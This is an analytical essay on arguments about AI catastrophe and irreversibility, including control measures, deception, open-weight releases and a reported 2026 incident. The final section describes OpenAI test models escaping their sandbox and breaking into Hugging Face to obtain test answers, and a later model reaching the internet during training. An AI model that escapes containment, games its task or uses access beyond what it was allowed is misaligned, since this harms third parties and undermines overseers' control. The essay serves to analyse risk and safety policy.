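The analogy makes the second premise plausible, but it is a single, imperfect case. Developers can, to some extent, look inside their models, test them before release and retrain them when they misbehave, and evolution had no equivalent. Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, attacked the book in an essay that a critic reposted with comments as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The charge of unfalsifiability has some merit. If a model's bad behavior confirms the theory, and its good behavior is dismissed as temporary, then no observation of present models can count against the theory.

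In a milder case that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, researchers rewarded an AI for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. This is specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor think that agents trained this way will mostly be useless in the real world rather than dangerous. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals them, they expect its owners to shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of something important.

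By 2025 and 2026 the evidence went beyond games. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour. Grey and Segerie use "deception" only for cases where a model's outputs conflict with what its internal representations suggest, so a merely surprising answer does not count. OpenAI was still publishing reports of misaligned behaviour in its own models in autumn 2026, and some of its models escaped a test environment that year. The second premise is therefore already true in a weak form, because existing systems sometimes act on aims that nobody meant to give them.

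The argument for a permanent loss depends on a stronger claim, that a system could keep an unintended aim across many situations and despite its developers' attempts to train it out. Laboratory results provide little evidence about this. Testers often construct situations to provoke bad behaviour, which helps them find it but is a poor way to measure how common it is in ordinary use. A model that lies to get a good score in one test may have no lasting aim. Researchers can also report only the deception they detect, so published cases show that people can catch some of it but not how much they miss.

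### Power, and the chimpanzees

In a well-known thought experiment, somebody gives a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It acquires factories, money and freedom from interference because they help it make more, and it eventually uses resources that people need to live. The AI does this without hostility to people, and nearly any other open-ended goal would lead to the same result.

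The "nearly any" in the third premise needs qualifying. An AI whose aim is to draft one email gains nothing by taking over a power station. An AI has the most reason to seek power when its aim has no natural end point and it plans far ahead. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same reservation when summarising the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument. They note that control over resources might help a system achieve another objective, but it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power. The aims and planning horizons that developers choose therefore matter a good deal, and commercial developers want agents that can complete long projects without help.

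Musk's comparison with chimpanzees skips much of this argument. If AI is to people as people are to chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine people staying in charge. The comparison does show that a species doesn't stay in control just because it was there first or is physically strong, since chimpanzees are stronger than people and are not in control.

But Musk assumes the first premise by saying "if", and his comparison also assumes the second, because people displaced chimpanzees while pursuing their own aims, which competed for the same land. The comparison also omits the main advantage people have and chimpanzees lacked, which is that people design and test AI systems, decide which to release and can keep a means of switching them off. Musk needs a reason to think people will waste these opportunities to keep control. The chimpanzees' fate also resembles permanent disempowerment, with a severe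 loss of numbers, more than extinction, since people have cleared much of their forest without setting out to kill them, and wild chimpanzees still exist.

LeCun rejects this reasoning. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports that, when he was Meta's AI chief, he complained that the debate about existential risk confuses intelligence with dominance, and said that even among humans the smartest are not the ones in charge. He is right that clever people without money or allies rarely get their way. But the third premise relies on power being useful, not on an urge to dominate. A system with no interest in status could still find that more computers would help it finish its task. Politicians can also overrule physicists partly because the two are close in ability, compared with the differences Musk has in mind.

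The better objection to Musk concerns the source of power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. They point out that modern people have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but different knowledge and tools. Measured by power, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. If so, the gulf between people and chimpanzees owes much to knowledge and tools accumulated over a very long time, and a brilliant mind without them would be roughly as powerful as a brilliant Stone Age hunter.

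This counts against the idea that intelligence turns into power by itself, but an AI would not start from the Stone Age, because it already has most of what people have written down. It lacks money, machinery, legal authority and passwords, which it can get only by being granted them, tricking people into granting them, or taking them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI are external like these, so a system cannot escape them by improving its own design. Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable AI to gain power whatever people do, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that preventing AI from gaining power is the most promising place to intervene.

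Their opponents answer that people will hand power over to AI. The AI Futures Project argues that the pace will depend on the least careful adopters. In 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI had built into his social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the AI Futures Project describes as untested. X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. That same summer, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including xAI. Both examples fit badly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations require a system to work well on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones.

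Narayanan and Kapoor can point to self-driving cars as an industry where safer companies have done better. Waymo had the strongest reputation for safety and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They add that critics often accuse Tesla, Musk's carmaker, of using its customers as testers, and that it remains to be seen how much this will harm the company. They concede that social media companies have not been rewarded for safety in the same way, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. A misaligned AI that behaved well until late on would be more like social media than like a car, since there would be no failure to investigate until it was too late to learn from it.

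### Would people notice in time?

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the fourth premise with a simple difference,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand and interrupt them, and G is the gap between the two. The gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster than control. Nobody has an agreed way to measure either quantity, so the equation cannot produce a forecast or a danger level. A growing gap may still leave an ample margin of safety, and a constant one may already be unsafe. Its use is to show that "AI is getting more powerful" and "AI is getting out of control" are separate claims.

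Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling AI without first solving alignment does not seem particularly hard. They have in mind methods that engineers already use. An operator can give each system only the access it needs for its task, install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold, make its actions reversible wherever possible, and use a simpler, more reliable AI to monitor a more capable one. Auditors can test systems before and during use. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out human approval of every decision, because the person either ends up approving everything without checking or loses out to a rival who skips the check.

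An AI that hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them would defeat much of this testing. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a central reason for despair, since a sufficiently capable deceiver would also behave well in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an important engineering problem. They argue that defenders can examine the inside of the system, use other AI systems to detect lies, and protect hospitals, banks and laboratories directly, so that a misaligned AI would still have to break through the defences that keep out human attackers.

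The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods are valuable while AI is near human level, and its own scenario uses them to gain time, but it doubts that they will last. It argues that a good password stops an ordinary criminal but not a determined intelligence agency, and that people who have to worry about foreign spies also try to make sure their own staff are loyal. The equivalent for AI is alignment, which means giving the systems aims that they have no reason to conceal. The comparison is fair if the AI is as resourceful as an intelligence agency. Ordinary security is still very useful against today's models, although the 2026 escape at OpenAI shows that it can fail.

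Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero and further research could show it. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements then settled the question. They consider nuclear war different because no amount of observation could make anyone certain about it.

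The AI Futures Project rejects this distinction because estimates of the chance of nuclear war also rest on judgment. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16 percent, and another quarter put it above 40 percent. The group compares misalignment with Covid-19 in early March 2020, when some commentators dismissed the possibility of a pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. It argues that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger were absent.

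Their argument about probability is stronger, but they overstate what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Narayanan and Kapoor favor a different kind of preparation, such as hardening critical infrastructure and improving cybersecurity, which would help against both terrorists and misaligned AI. In May 2026 they defended that approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replying to a critic who accepted their account of AI's economic effects but thought AI's risks justified limits on what companies may release. His position is consistent, as they had already acknowledged, because their economic and safety arguments rest on different grounds.

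The 2025 essay leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified systems and needs separate treatment. Musk's two most specific examples are a system that starts a war after being told to raise the value of defence investments and one that orders a nuclear launch. Both fall partly or wholly within that exclusion, so the most detailed sceptical case does not fully address them.

The other exception is newer. In 2025 the two wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk published in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. This is a real concession, since the AI Futures Project's case rests on that possibility. Narayanan added that he was not very worried about it, because no breakthrough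 in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. That reason addresses the worry about jobs but not the one about control.

### Why extinction needs a separate argument

Even if the first four premises are true and a powerful, misaligned AI is beyond anyone's control, it does not follow that everyone dies, because scattered populations might survive the end of civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps an extinction scenario has to include, each of which needs its own evidence. A dangerous process must have serious effects in the real world and spread widely, attempts to stop it must fail, civilisation must suffer a catastrophe, and survival and recovery must then fail.

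The most direct attempt to test the final steps comes from RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would want to, and they counted nothing less as extinction. They examined three dangers that people commonly regard as existential.

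| Danger | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | Too few warheads to reach everyone or to irradiate all usable farmland |
| Engineered pandemic | Plausibly | Isolated communities would have to be reached as well |
| Climate change | Not through carbon dioxide, but possibly through far more potent gases | Production on a huge scale that escapes international monitoring |

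The RAND team supposed that an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. They estimated that the fires would still produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and that some people would survive. RAND's analysis therefore implies that the nuclear launch in Musk's example would probably not cause extinction.

The team was more worried about pandemics. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the researchers judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality, and that AI could help spread it across the world. The pathogens would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening.

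In the climate case, ordinary warming would leave some places habitable, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a smaller mass of them than the plastic people make each year could leave nowhere to live.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The team thinks an AI could cause extinction only if it made that its objective, gained control of the key physical systems, persuaded people to help it and hid what it was doing for long enough, and kept operating after human society had collapsed.

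This is the best available evidence that extinction is a much stronger claim than loss of control, but it is otherwise not very reassuring. The team failed to rule out two of the three routes, which comes close to refuting its own hypothesis. It also examined only three known dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find methods that people have not thought of, and Vermeer mentions the claim that it would use novel technology such as nanotechnology. No study of known methods could refute that. But an appeal to unknown methods is not evidence that they exist, and people who make it have to rely on the general point that much more capable opponents tend to win in ways their victims did not foresee.

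The first of Vermeer's four requirements, that the AI aim to cause extinction, is also stricter than the misalignment argument. An AI that wanted the Earth's surface for its own purposes could kill everyone as a side effect, much as a construction company destroys an anthill. It would still need the other three capabilities, which include recruiting human helpers and surviving without human maintenance. Recruiting helpers would be hard if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will not become much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI that killed its operators would also need machines to run power stations and repair computers. Few such machines exist today, but Musk's plan to fill the economy with humanoid robots would, if it succeeded, remove much of that obstacle.

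AI could permanently disempower people more easily than it could kill them all. An AI that controlled governments, armies and most of the economy would not have to find the isolated communities that could survive the pandemic in the RAND study, and it could keep human engineers at work instead of replacing them. People might even hand over control willingly, over many years and without a crisis. Their numbers and spread across the planet help protect the species from extinction, but would not prevent this loss of control, because scattered survivors could not overrule an AI that ran everything else. The RAND study therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI will kill everyone, but almost no reason to doubt Musk's newer forecast that people will lose control. Anyone who rejects that forecast has to rely on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people will keep withholding power from AI systems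 even when handing it over is profitable.

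## When an action counts as irreversible

Handing power to AI would be a permanent loss only if people could never take it back. Musk used a similar idea in 2017 to argue for early regulation, saying that regulators who waited for the harm would act "too late". But people call several things irreversible, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the others.

### Outcomes, acts, processes and options

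Extinction is the clearest example of an irreversible outcome. Survivors might repair a collapsed civilisation, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that rebuilding institutions cannot reverse extinction, so people can only prevent it. Other permanent outcomes are harder to recognise, because a society that has not recovered two centuries after a disaster might still recover later.

An act can be impossible to take back whatever its outcome. Someone who publishes a file can delete the original but not the copies that strangers have made. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026), a paper on computer work that resists automation, gives other examples of acts performed on a screen, including a judge's published sentence, a trader's deal and an oncologist's decision to begin chemotherapy. But an appeal court can quash the sentence, and the trader can usually sell again, perhaps at a loss. Nobody can return the time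 the prisoner has served. People can often reverse an act and still be left with some of its effects, so the effects need examining.

Some actions start a process that people can stop only early on. A walker who drops a match in dry grass can stamp out the flame in the first few seconds, and a fire crew may put it out within the first hour. After that, the fire may burn until it runs out of grass, and picking up the match does nothing to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about off switches, which may prevent further harm but don't undo what other people and machines have already done with a system's output.

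An action, or a failure to act, can also close off an option. Musk sued OpenAI too late and, unless an appeal succeeds, has permanently lost his claim. The deadline passed without any visible harm. Ord's example of the parents who do not educate their child involves the same kind of loss. People easily overlook such losses because there is no event to notice.

### Harmless irreversible acts, and the opposite

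Most irreversible acts do no harm. Nobody can uncook an egg, and hardly anyone who has learned to read could forget how. When health workers eradicated smallpox, they wanted the result to be irreversible.

An aircraft passes its "point of no return" when it no longer has enough fuel to fly back to where it took off. Long flights do this routinely because they have enough fuel to reach an airport ahead.

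Scientists have taken irreversible steps that frightened people at the time but did not have the feared effect. Some feared that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, which it could never have done. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a more worrying example. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect people, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The researchers soon published the work, and nobody can make it secret again. More than twenty years later there is no known attack that used it, perhaps because almost nobody can get hold of smallpox, but the knowledge is still available to anyone who does.

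A reversible act can be far worse than an irreversible one. On the night of 14 April 1912 the *Titanic* was steaming at about 22 knots through waters where other ships had reported ice. Her officers could have slowed down at any time that evening and would only have arrived later, but nobody gave the order. By most accounts the lookouts saw the iceberg less than a minute before the ship struck it. By then it was too late to reverse the decision to keep up speed, and about 1,500 people died.

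Knowing that somebody *could* reverse a decision therefore says little about safety unless there is also reason to think that somebody will.

### Reversible at what cost, and for whom

Reversibility is a matter of degree. Verbruggen's *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013) describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. A change's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost.

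Whether a substitute can make up for a loss depends on what people valued in the original. A new cup replaces a broken one if its owner only wanted to drink from it, but not if she valued it because it had been her grandmother's. The dispute over whether machines could be worthy successors to humanity likewise depends on what people value in humanity.

Whether an action counts as irreversible can depend on the time scale. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 scientific papers that made substantial use of the terms and found that about three quarters never defined them. Some researchers use "irreversible" to mean final. Others mean that recovery would take too long on a chosen time scale, which can be a "political" one of less than a century or an "ethical" one of 1,000 or even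 10,000 years.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, has changed its definition of "irreversible". Its fifth assessment report compared the time a system needs to recover naturally with the time it took to reach the damaged state. Its sixth compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest". Suppose loggers fell a wood in a week and it needs 80 years to grow back. Under the older definition the change looks irreversible, because 80 years is much longer than a week. Under the newer one it is irreversible if the period of interest is a decade, but not if it is a thousand years. Neither definition takes account of deliberate repair, which matters a great deal when the damage is to institutions that do not recover by themselves.

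Reversing a change can also be harder than causing it. Buhr and colleagues quote the climate scientist Tim Lenton, who describes systems that stay in their new state even after the pressure on them falls below the level that tipped them into it. Recovery then takes a larger change in the opposite direction. Lenton adds that a change may be reversible in principle but not in practice.

How easily an action can be reversed also depends on how many people must agree to reverse it. Someone who has sold a house can get it back only if the buyer is willing. No single country could repair the ozone layer by giving up the chemicals that damaged it. Nearly every government had to agree to phase them out, which they did under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering. If a few large producers had refused, the same damage would have been much harder to reverse.

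Whether an action is irreversible also depends on whose resources are available. A village may be unable to restore topsoil that has washed away, while its national government could pay for the work. One loss can also make the next harder to reverse, because a village that has spent its savings on the first repair has nothing left for another.

European rules on AI treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) counts changes as irreversible if they are permanent or need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by its drafters published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign it agree to report an incident within two days if their model led to serious and irreversible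 disruption of critical infrastructure, but have ten days if it led to a death. Irreversibility alone cannot explain the difference, since a death is permanent. A more likely reason is that a failing power grid keeps doing damage, so a quick report can still limit the harm.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects in time to matter without more sacrifice than they could bear. This definition deliberately includes some actions that could physically be reversed. If reversing an action would take forty years and the consent of every government, and the harm would arrive in five years, the possibility of reversal makes no practical difference.

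### The point of no return

The last chance to prevent an outcome can come long before the outcome. The *Titanic* took two hours and forty minutes to sink, but the officers' last chance to avoid the iceberg passed before the collision. The last chance also differs from one outcome to another. The owners had settled on lifeboats for only about half of those aboard before the ship sailed, so the last chance to carry enough for everyone passed days before the last chance to save the ship.

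Daniel Kokotajlo applies this to AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argues that people choosing careers should plan around the day when those working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. That day may come years before AI governs anything, and even before anyone deploys a superhuman system. Somebody who expects AI to take control of the world in twenty years could therefore be too late if they choose a career that will start to produce results in fifteen.

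He gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. The AI's conquest might take years, but it is already "game over". In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

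Ord treats delayed disasters the same way. Convergence Analysis quotes him explaining that his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years includes a slow one, such as climate change, if its point of no return falls within that period. A disaster that people made unavoidable in 2090 would therefore count toward this century's risk even if it arrived in 2300.

The idea is sound, but Kokotajlo's definition is loose because it concerns what "AI risk reducers" can do. A group of researchers could lose all its influence while governments kept theirs. In his first example, no one has an aligned system or the time to make one, which is close to a real point of no return. The other two describe political defeats, which may be reversible because politics can change quickly. In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company called for the industry to slow down, which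 few people would have predicted that summer.

Kokotajlo also concedes that people may lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. If so, no single day marks the point when it becomes too late. Suppose the chance that people could still prevent a bad outcome falls from 80 percent to 60, then 30, then 5. Someone has to choose which number counts as "too late", and two people who agree on every figure could name dates years apart. A date is a useful shorthand, but planners need to know about the decline itself.

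No one can be sure that the point of no return has passed, either, and wrongly believing that it has could do harm, because people who think they are too late stop trying. Whether it is too late also depends on which outcome is meant, as Musk's remarks in 2026 show. When he called AI progress "inexorable" in July, he was in effect saying that the last chance to stop AI development had gone. In September he wanted rival labs to test each other's models before release, which makes sense only if people can still influence how AI turns out. The two positions are compatible, since halting AI and preventing a catastrophe are different aims, but "you can't do anything about it" is true at most of halting AI.

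### How recovery changes the risk

Even when nobody can prevent a disaster, people may still recover from it. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two with a formula:

P(existential) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

C is a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation. Q is the chance that, if C happens, people still avoid all three existential endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment). Survivors who rebuild their cities but never regain a say over their future have still reached the third endpoint. The final term is the chance of reaching an endpoint without any such catastrophe, for example by gradually handing over control.

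Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these quantities, so these figures are only an illustration. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.10, the chance of avoiding the endpoints after a catastrophe is 0.90, and the chance of reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe is 0.02, then the existential risk is 0.10 × (1 − 0.90) + 0.02 = 0.03, or 3 percent.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of avoiding the endpoints afterwards | Chance of an endpoint without catastrophe | Existential risk |
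|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.030 |
| Halve the chance of catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| Improve recovery | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| Halve the route without catastrophe | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Raising the chance of recovery from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the chance that recovery fails, so it reduces the risk as much as halving the chance of catastrophe does, though it sounds like a much smaller achievement. Neither change reduces the 0.02, which is two thirds of the total in this example and would remain even if recovery were certain. Anyone who thinks, as Musk now seems to, that people will lose control while living comfortably is worried mainly about this last term, which stockpiles and backup power stations would do little to reduce.

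The formula is true by the rules of probability, whatever the numbers, so it cannot show that AI is dangerous. Looking at only one part of it can also be misleading. Suppose the 0.10 consists of milder catastrophes, with a probability of 0.08 and a 97.5 percent chance of recovery, and severe ones, with a probability of 0.02 and a 60 percent chance of recovery. The average chance of recovery is then the original 0.90. If a new safeguard prevented all the milder catastrophes, the existential risk would fall from 0.030 to 0.028, even though the average chance of recovery would drop to 0.60.

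The same institutions, communications and experts may be needed both to prevent a catastrophe and to recover from one, so a single failure can make a catastrophe more likely and recovery less likely.

### A test for any action

Four questions are enough to sort most cases:

1. Can anyone undo it? The question covers the effects as well as the act, since deleting a file does not delete its copies.
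2. Who could do so, and who else would have to agree? A legal right to reverse a decision counts for little if its holder lacks the money, staff or knowledge to use it.
3. How fast? People have to notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the effects spread beyond their reach. Automatic limits can save time by cutting in before anyone understands what has gone wrong.
4. What follows if nobody does? The answer may be nothing much, a disaster that people could recover from, or one of the existential endpoints.

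## Acts on AI systems that cannot be taken back

Once an AI company publishes a model's weights, nobody can undo it. Companies have also lost control of models during testing and training, and have begun to let models do part of the work of building the next ones. They have been able to recover from both so far, partly because the models that escaped their control did not try to remain outside it.

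### Publishing a model's weights

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that developers adjust in training. To continue a piece of text, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, through many rounds of multiplication and addition, to calculate a probability for each possible next word. The software that does this is short and easy to get, so almost everything a developer has paid for is in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

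OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on machines they control, and customers send in requests. Developers of open-weight models, such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI in China, let anyone download the weights. Taking them down later achieves little, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody put it on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown notices did not undo the leak. Licences don't help much either. Moonshot's custom licence for its Kimi K3 model may restrain a business, but a criminal in another country can ignore it.

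Once a company publishes an AI model, it cannot apply later safety fixes to the copies people have downloaded. A company that runs its own model can retrain it, filter requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it, and every customer gets the change at once. After publication it can only release a better version and hope that people switch. This works well enough for web browsers, because their users want them to be secure, but somebody who wants an AI model for crime will prefer the version without the fix. They can also remove the model's protections, as Semafor reports in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A little extra training on examples of obedient answers is often enough to make a model less likely to refuse requests.

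GPT-2 is the best-known case of a developer withholding a model over safety concerns and later releasing it. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. The press reported that OpenAI thought it too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers from Brown University had already built and published a copy of about the same size.

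The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, stored in a file of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of a high-definition film. Copies are still widespread, and students use them to learn how language models work. People later filled the web with machine-written text, but they used much better models. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was therefore irreversible, but it did no harm comparable to what the company had feared.

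GPT-2 shows that a developer's alarm is a weak guide to what a release will do. But the model was harmless largely because it was not very good and tended to lose coherence after a few paragraphs, so it is little guide to the effects of releasing a model that can break into computers. The staged release is a better precedent. OpenAI could not take back any stage, but it could have stopped after each one, and the public lost almost nothing by waiting nine months.

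### What open-weight models can do now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Government evaluators have focused most on hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from an earlier gap of six to ten months. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Barry's newer *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Barry used Epoch's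 index rather than AISI's tests, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has widened again.

The two institutes also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test was a simulated company network with no defenders, in which an attacker has to get through 32 steps. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it initial access to the network, which they had deliberately made vulnerable.

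A separate set of 41 tasks required complete exploits, meaning attacks that work from start to finish. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models completed 20 and that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 completed any. AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses without human help once someone had directed it at them and given it access.

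That is a real danger to a dentist's office or a small-town council, and a modest one to a bank. The lag between closed and open-weight models matters more than what open-weight models can do now, because it gives a rough date by which everyone will have access to the abilities of today's closed models. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's strongest models broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face. If the lag stays at six or seven months, open-weight models will be able to do something similar in 2027, and no company can switch them off.

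### The case for openness

The best argument for open weights comes from the same break-in. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

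Openness has other advantages. Users can adapt an open-weight model to their own needs, outside researchers can examine it closely, and no company can withdraw it from people who rely on it. This last advantage exists because the release cannot be undone, and it may be the main attraction for a hospital or a small country.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

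Papadatos has the stronger argument about hospitals. A defence can spread as fast as an attack only if the slowest victims install it quickly, and many organisations take months to install an ordinary security update. Hugging Face's experience is also weaker evidence for open weights than it appears. The company said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models, and OpenAI later admitted it to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access. Closed models can therefore serve defenders too, if the vetting happens before the attack and extends to much less prominent organisations.

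The lag between the strongest AI tools and their freely downloadable equivalents may help defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI could favour the people protecting systems. If vetted defenders get the strongest tools half a year before everyone can download an equivalent, they have that time to find and repair the weaknesses those tools expose. Publishing a frontier model's weights on the day it finished training would remove that head start.

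Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but on present evidence it does not pose an existential risk. A hacked company can usually restore its systems, even if its stolen secrets stay exposed. Each new release also adds only the capabilities that already downloadable models lack, so a model slightly better than GLM-5.3 would change little.

The exception would be a model that gave its users a destructive ability they could not get elsewhere. The obvious example is help with engineering a disease, since RAND's researchers thought a pandemic was a plausible route to extinction. The evaluations of GLM and Kimi described here concern hacking, so they don't show whether either model is safe in biology. A developer might also discover the ability only after publishing the model, as users find better ways to use it, and could not then correct the mistake.

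### When a model gets out

By contrast, the people involved in the July incident were able to repair most of the damage. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased prototype, could hack, and had reduced their usual refusals to find the upper limit. The models got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

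Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI (2026), all the evidence suggests that they were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. This is specification gaming, as in the boat-racing example, but with a real victim. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected agents with this fault to be mostly useless in the real world, but these agents were very capable even though they didn't understand what the test was for.

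Hugging Face's systems detected the intrusion, which had spread over a weekend. The staff fixed the security flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that other developers rely on. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It also found that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. The only damage that could not be undone was that the agents had read private data, including some of Hugging Face's internal datasets.

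Recovery depended on Hugging Face and OpenAI cooperating. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack when it published its first account on 16 July. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that the models were its own. A victim can shut an intruder out of its systems, but only whoever runs the model can turn it off, and a less scrupulous owner might have kept quiet.

OpenAI immediately halted research in which models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored it in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored.

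A similar but smaller incident followed on 20 September, when a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model's environment was supposed to be secure and have no internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using a stored copy of web pages instead.

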